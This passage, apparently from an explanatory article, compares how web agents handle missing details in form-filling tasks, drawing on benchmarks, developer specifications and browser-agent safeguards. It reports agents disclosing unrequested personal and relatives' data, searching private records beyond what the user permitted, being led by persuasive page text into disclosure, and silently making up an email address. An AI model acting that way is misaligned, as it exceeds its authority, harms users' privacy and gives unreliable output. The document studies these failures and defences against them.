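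| Same, with advice to avoid sensitive records | 38.3% | 20.8% | 54% |
| Same, with strict limits on sources and fields | 29.8% | 23.3% | 78% |

Even with an ordinary form, about half of the completed tasks involved extra disclosure. (The paper also gives a completion rate of 52.8% for the third condition, which would lower that condition's share to 20%.) Disclosure was worst in medical intake. With the ordinary form and all records available, models scored between 31% and 77% for disclosing the patient's own information, and they submitted nearly all the available details about relatives.

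These results depend on a strict definition that counts every optional field as unauthorised, including a family contact that many patients would gladly provide. The scores therefore partly measure how readily agents fill in optional fields, rather than how often they act against a user's wishes.

The researchers call the missing detail the main cause of disclosure. In the returns task, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 0% to 58% when the detail was missing. But in the travel task, several models disclosed more when nothing was missing, and persuasive text alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on returns from 3% to 92%. In the job application, three models silently made up an email address in every run. They disclosed nothing sensitive, but their applications failed.

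Agents with all three programs searched the sensitive records instead of asking the user. However, the experiment assumed that the user doesn't step in during the task, so it can't show what agents would do if someone were ready to answer.

*Persona2Web* rewards an agent for searching the user's records for a missing detail, but *GapLeak* treats the same search as exceeding the agent's authority. The difference is what the user has permitted, which the agent can't learn from the form.

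### Can a check prevent the extra disclosure?

Strict instructions made agents more careful but less useful. In the travel task, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 entered placeholders such as "N/A" in required fields and completed no bookings. *GapLeak* states in its introduction that disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks under the strict limits, but the average rates imply about 22%.

A check just before submission worked better. A separate model, GPT-5.5, compared the form with the user's summary and cleared any optional field whose content didn't come from the summary. In tests with three models, this cut the average score for the user's own information from 32.4% to 1.2%, and for other people's from 43.9% to 1.4%. The completion rate stayed at 65%.

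The check doesn't clear required fields, because clearing them would make the submission fail. GPT-5.4 sometimes put sensitive information in these fields, such as an employer's name under "professional experience". The check also wouldn't help if a website required an unnecessary field. For clarify-to-personalise queries, it could remove too much. If an agent correctly looked up the user's preferred gender of doctor and entered it in an optional field, the check would delete it because it wasn't in the summary. To avoid this, the check would need to take into account which look-ups the user had allowed.

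*Minim* (2026) filters information before the agent sees a page. It scores each element of the page from 0 to 10 on how sensitive it is and how much the task requires it. For example, a login code visible in an open inbox would score high for sensitivity and low for necessity in most tasks. This could stop the agent from reading private information, whereas a check at submission controls only what the agent sends.

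### What do developers tell their models?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, accepts that agents must fill in some missing details because confirming every step would be impractical. The model and user should first agree on which subtasks the model may pursue, what money, time, data and access it may use, and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and use of the saved travel account, then asks for one confirmation before it books anything.

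OpenAI says the model should first try to fill gaps from context or trusted sources, and question the user "only when uncertainty persists". If a user asks who is on "the roster of the giants", the model can answer for the San Francisco baseball team if its memory shows that the user is a fan. Without that memory, simply assuming the San Francisco team counts as a violation. When a question would be trivial, it may be better to state an assumption instead, because the user can correct it, unlike a silent guess.

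The instructions also cover what the agent sends to websites. When the model asks the user to confirm a sensitive action, it should explain what information it will send, who will receive it, and whether the recipient seems trustworthy. OpenAI treats a web request that contains sensitive data as a side effect, like spending money. In its example, a web page recommends an instant tax check that would put the user's social security number in a web address, and the model looks for a safer source instead.

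An agent that looks up a personal detail instead of asking for it may exceed what the user agreed to, for example by searching their email for the name of their clinic. In the *Model Spec*, the limits on scope and side effects are "root" rules, which neither users nor developers can override, while the advice to look before asking is only a guideline. An agent that needs a record outside the agreed scope should therefore seek approval, even if the record probably contains the answer. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to these rules.

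Models don't always follow the instructions. In OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the *Model Spec* as a whole 87% of the time. The *Model Spec* warns models about recipients that request unnecessary information, yet GPT-5.4 had a disclosure score of 86% on *GapLeak*'s persuasive returns form.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly tells the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long autonomous tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid losing time while waiting, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse.

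Instructions inside a product may be blunter. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco quotes one that apparently comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It tells the model that the user "cannot answer questions mid-task" and that it should take reversible steps without asking, stopping only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. This is one user's account, and Milco suspects not everyone's copy includes the instruction. In a web agent, such a rule would protect privacy only if the agent recognised that disclosing personal details is irreversible.

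### What do released browser agents do?

Kim and colleagues gave their agents a browsing history because they thought this was closest to how real agents would get information about users. The agent described in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, however, has its own browser on a remote computer and doesn't use the history, open tabs or saved passwords from the user's browser. It can use connected apps, such as an email account, and it stays signed in to websites between tasks. OpenAI also advises users to name the website and include relevant details and constraints, in effect advising against underspecified requests.

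By default, the agent asks permission before it visits a new website. Users can set it to ask only when an address seems unsafe or not to ask at all, though OpenAI doesn't recommend the second option. The agent also asks before actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment, such as confirming a booking or paying. Users enter passwords in a secure form that the model can't see.

ChatGPT Wallet applies a similar idea to payments. OpenAI announced it in November 2026 in *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino version of its release notes. The user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. A substitute payment credential hides the real card details from both the agent and the seller, so neither receives more than the payment requires.

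These safeguards protect passwords, card numbers and commitments better than they protect ordinary personal details. Permission to visit a clinic's website doesn't settle what the agent may type there, and by the time the agent asks the user to confirm the booking, it has usually filled in the form. *GapLeak* objects to any approval at the end of a task because the agent has by then read the sensitive records, and the user may simply approve a form that looks complete. It recommends involving the user earlier, when the agent wants to open a new source.

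### Control or convenience?

Asking lets the user decide how much to disclose. A user booking a clinic appointment can answer "a check-up" and so choose what the clinic learns, whereas an agent that checks their search history might find a symptom they had looked up. A broad question such as "Is there anything the doctor should know?" can still draw out more information than a booking needs, while "Would you prefer a female doctor?" asks for a single preference.

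But too many questions can weaken the control they are meant to give users. OpenAI warns that people who must repeatedly confirm trivial actions may start to approve everything automatically. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, 2025) studied 15 users and found that they often misunderstood what agents did with their data, and wanted to control it without constant interruptions. Its tool therefore pauses the agent only for highly sensitive information, which the user must allow or deny. For less sensitive information, it applies protective defaults and shows the options in a side panel.

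Look-ups spare the user this effort, but they require standing access to the history, which the user may forget they have granted. The user also doesn't see which entries the agent reads, including irrelevant ones that a poor search returns. A program on the user's own device could reduce this exposure by searching the history and passing on only "prefers female doctors", not the underlying entries.

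Permission for a single task would have some of the advantages of both. For the doctor's appointment, the user could let the agent search past clinic bookings and give the clinic their name, date of birth and insurer, but require it to ask before using or sending anything else. The user would answer only one question at the start, and the agent's access would end once it had made the booking.
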